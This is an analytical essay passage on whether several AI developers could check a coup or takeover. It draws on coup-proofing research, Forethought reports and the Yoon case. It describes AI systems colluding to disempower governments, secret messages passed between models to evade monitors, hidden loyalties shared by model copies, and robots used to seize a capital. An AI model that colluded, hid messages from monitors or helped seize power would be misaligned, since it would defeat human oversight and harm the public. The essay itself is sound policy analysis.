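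Investigators arrested Yoon on 15 January, when most of the guards no longer resisted. He received five years in prison for using the guards to block his arrest and for other offenses, and an appeals court raised the sentence to seven (Turki, *South Korea*, 2026). The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence in July (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

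Executive coups are common enough for this limit to matter. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted 147 between 1950 and 2022. De Bruin wrote in 2021 that if she were starting her book again, she might say more about what it implies and doesn't imply for events other than traditional coups.

Unlike presidential guards, AI developers do not report to the head of state. If a general or the chief executive of one company tried to seize power, the other companies would not be under his orders, though they would have to refuse a president who tried. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest one reason why having several developers might help. Every leading project will probably work closely with the US government, but the president has limited attention to divide among them, so several projects would probably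 stay more independent than a single one. Even so, companies in the same country depend on the same government for contracts and permits.

A better response is to have different AI systems report to different institutions. Forethought proposes giving all political parties access to AI for strategic planning, and having legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee any central project. A legislature with its own capable AI would have something close to a counterweight that does not report to the ruler. De Bruin's data cannot show how well that would work, because the forces she counts report to the regime.

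### Why a rival would resist

Guards resist a coup because they expect the new rulers to disband their unit. An AI system has no such stake unless its training happens to produce one. Its conduct depends on how its developer trained it and on who can retrain it.

The owners of a rival company have something to lose, since a new dictator might take their business, but the company commands no troops. It could warn the government or withdraw its services. To stop another company's robots, it would need to have its own systems inside the army before a coup, much as a palace guard needs barracks near the palace.

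Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power, and would replace it mainly by training AI systems to obey the law. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that such systems could also report suspicious activity to several powerful people. The guard officer in the earlier numerical example waited when he thought the coup would probably succeed. AI systems might do better than guards in this respect. A system that refuses illegal orders whatever the odds would not wait, so plotters would gain nothing by announcing that they had already won.

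But AI systems would not stop a coup just by refusing to join it. To stop it, loyal systems would have to act against subverted ones, and a government might reasonably fear weapons that decide for themselves when the constitution is in danger.

Forethought's more speculative suggestions include a rule that autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens at home, although they could fight foreign invaders or other AI systems there. Under that rule, a loyal robot could attack a subverted robot but not the general who subverted it. The same report recommends remote off-switches under human control. An off-switch works whether or not the machine has a motive to stop, but the official who holds it still needs a reason and the courage to use it.

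A rule to obey the law also gives less guidance in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that would lead military systems to support a coup. Yoon's guards had twelve days to reconsider, and many did, but robots with identical training would probably all change sides or all stay loyal.

### Whether the rivals would be independent

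Human guards can each make their own decision, but all copies of an AI model have the same training and internal parameters. Any hidden loyalty in one copy is therefore in all of them, and an instruction that activates it in one should activate it in the rest. Copies of one model thus count as a single force for counterbalancing, no matter how many robots they operate.

Models from different companies are less alike but still have a lot in common. The blog post *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) points out that leading models use variants of the same architecture, learn from overlapping internet data and run mostly on Nvidia chips. One flaw could therefore affect several of them. The post recommends diversifying suppliers of both models and chips. It cites as precedent a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two plants to be able to make critical military electronics.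 That policy protected the military if one plant failed, but would not have helped against a design error that both plants copied.

AI systems without a common flaw might still cooperate against people. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* makes this objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It compares people who rely on rival AIs to children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children can reward informers from a treasure chest, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

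Monitoring has a similar problem, because a monitor must be clever enough to understand the AI it watches, and one that clever might also betray its overseers. According to the supplement, AI models can already send one another secret messages, even when their developers trained them separately. In De Bruin's account, by contrast, guard commanders and generals have few ordinary reasons to meet.

The objection is strongest when AI systems pursue goals of their own. Ajeya Cotra, in *Planned Obsolescence*, describes a military case in which American and Chinese AI systems have different goals but cooperate to disempower both governments. Adding developers may achieve little against that danger. The objection is weaker when a person is trying to take over, because another company's law-abiding systems have no obvious reason to help. Its strength therefore depends mainly on whether developers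 can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend.

Hector Zenil and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar doubts about control. Their paper appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus, according to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026). They argue that no one can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI will be aligned, or act as people intend. They would therefore encourage a variety of AI systems with different aims to keep one another in check. The preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), states that the probability of every agent turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. It assumes that the agents have "orthogonal objectives", or unrelated aims.

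The protection gained from having several developers depends largely on the assumption that their systems fail independently. Suppose each of three systems has a 10 percent chance of turning harmful. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If half of each system's risk comes from a flaw they all share, the probability is about 5 percent, and adding more systems with the same flaw will not bring it below 5 percent.

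One harmful system may also be enough for a takeover if the others fail to stop it. With three independent systems, the chance that at least one turns harmful is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single system. Three are then safer than one only if the others stop the harmful system more than about 63 percent of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

The researchers tested their idea with debates among ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5, LLaMA and Grok. One sample question was how to end the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". They prompted some systems to prioritize human welfare, others the environment, and others no particular values. A human expert tried to push the models toward extreme positions, as did two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama.

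King's College London reports that the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions but also hard to correct once they went wrong. Open models changed their positions more easily and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient. But a model that changes its position easily may also be easy to talk into a harmful one. The experiment does not answer the collusion objection, because the models only had to argue. None could gain power by colluding, and none had to stop another system from taking it.

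### How close the leading developers are

A military counterweight does not need to be as strong as the army. Even a small guard can hold a palace for a few hours, which gives other officers time to reconsider. AI systems that monitor one another probably need to be more evenly matched.

Few companies compete at the frontier. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Cotra says the same three companies had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But public comparisons cannot include unreleased models.

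Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a gap can open. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organizations access to secure their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the recipients as a few major technology companies.

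Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That lead is measured against the trend, not against competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, by about three months, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If the two models came out at about the same time, Mythos led by around four months, though the overlapping intervals make that figure very uncertain.

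The lead was also uneven. Epoch AI found a large improvement in exploiting known software flaws but an unclear improvement in finding flaws. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in the heavily audited curl library, but it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at one simulated network attack, while every other model failed each time. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an analysis of general ability by the writer Ramez Naam that put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

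Access to Claude Mythos Preview was narrow but not exclusive in Forethought's sense, because partner companies used the model and the British government's AI Security Institute tested it for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Still, Anthropic had a defensible reason to withhold an unusually capable system, and a developer planning something worse could give the same reason.

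Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. That would have prevented this gap, but it would also have let buyers use the model's hacking ability. As a compromise, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading company to sell its rivals access to models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

A lead of a few months also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. IAPS cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from eight. On those figures, a developer with a four-month lead used to have about 1.4 times its rival's capabilities and now has twice. If automated AI research cut the doubling time to a hypothetical one month, the same lead would give it 16 times its rival's capabilities. Cotra fears that society could then be "forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect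 ourselves from Claude".

### Provocation and prolonged conflict

De Bruin thinks the army's resentment helps explain why coup attempts become more likely after a ruler creates a new force. Executives might resent a government-backed competitor too, but they would have a more direct reason to act early, because their chance to seize power could disappear once the competitor caught up.

In a similar fictional scenario from Forethought, a company builds a vast base of factories and robots, and the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive responds by ordering the robots to build drones, which take control of the capital.

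There is no real case to check this parallel against. If it holds, the timing of a policy matters. Several leading AI developers already exist, and De Bruin's results imply that established counterweights leave the number of coup attempts about the same. A government would run the greatest risk if it let one company pull far ahead and only then built up a rival.

Evenly matched rivals might also turn a quick seizure of power into a long war, as General Wessin's separate force did in the Dominican Republic in 1965. How long a war between two AI-controlled forces would last is conjecture. It might last longer than one between soldiers, because robots do not tire and automated factories could replace those destroyed, or it might end within hours if one side could switch off the other's machines.

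A successful coup could be worse with AI than it was in the cases De Bruin studied. A general who takes power in an ordinary coup may lose it in the next one, but Forethought fears that AI could keep a coup leader in power indefinitely. Anyone who shares that fear has reason to accept a greater risk of war to prevent the coup.

### One project or several

Competition between developers has a more immediate drawback, because companies that race one another have less time to make their systems safe. Hadshar and Davidson examine whether Western countries should instead combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

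A single project would have no Western competitors to race. By pooling computing power, it might also extend the American lead over China and leave more time for caution at the most dangerous stage. It would have fewer systems to protect and access to the government's best security, which might make it easier to stop spies from stealing its models.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these gains would be large. Regulation could reduce racing between companies, and competition can improve safety when customers want safe products or rivals expose one another's failures. China might respond to a single American project by centralizing its own work, which could cancel out the larger lead. One huge project would also be a more attractive target for theft, and governments could help several companies improve their security.

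They worry most about the concentration of power. Designers could give a single project internal checks and require it to sell access widely, but its leaders could later abandon these policies. If there are several companies, each has to offer good products to survive.

They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that centralization would be harmful on balance. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and acknowledge that people who think the risk is higher might reasonably prefer one project. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

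Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a single international project with a monopoly on AGI, designed so that the leading country cannot easily slide into dictatorship. Several governments, rather than several companies, would then check one another within the project. The project would need a way to stop its most powerful member from ignoring the others. Rival companies would face the same problem if one developer were far ahead of them.
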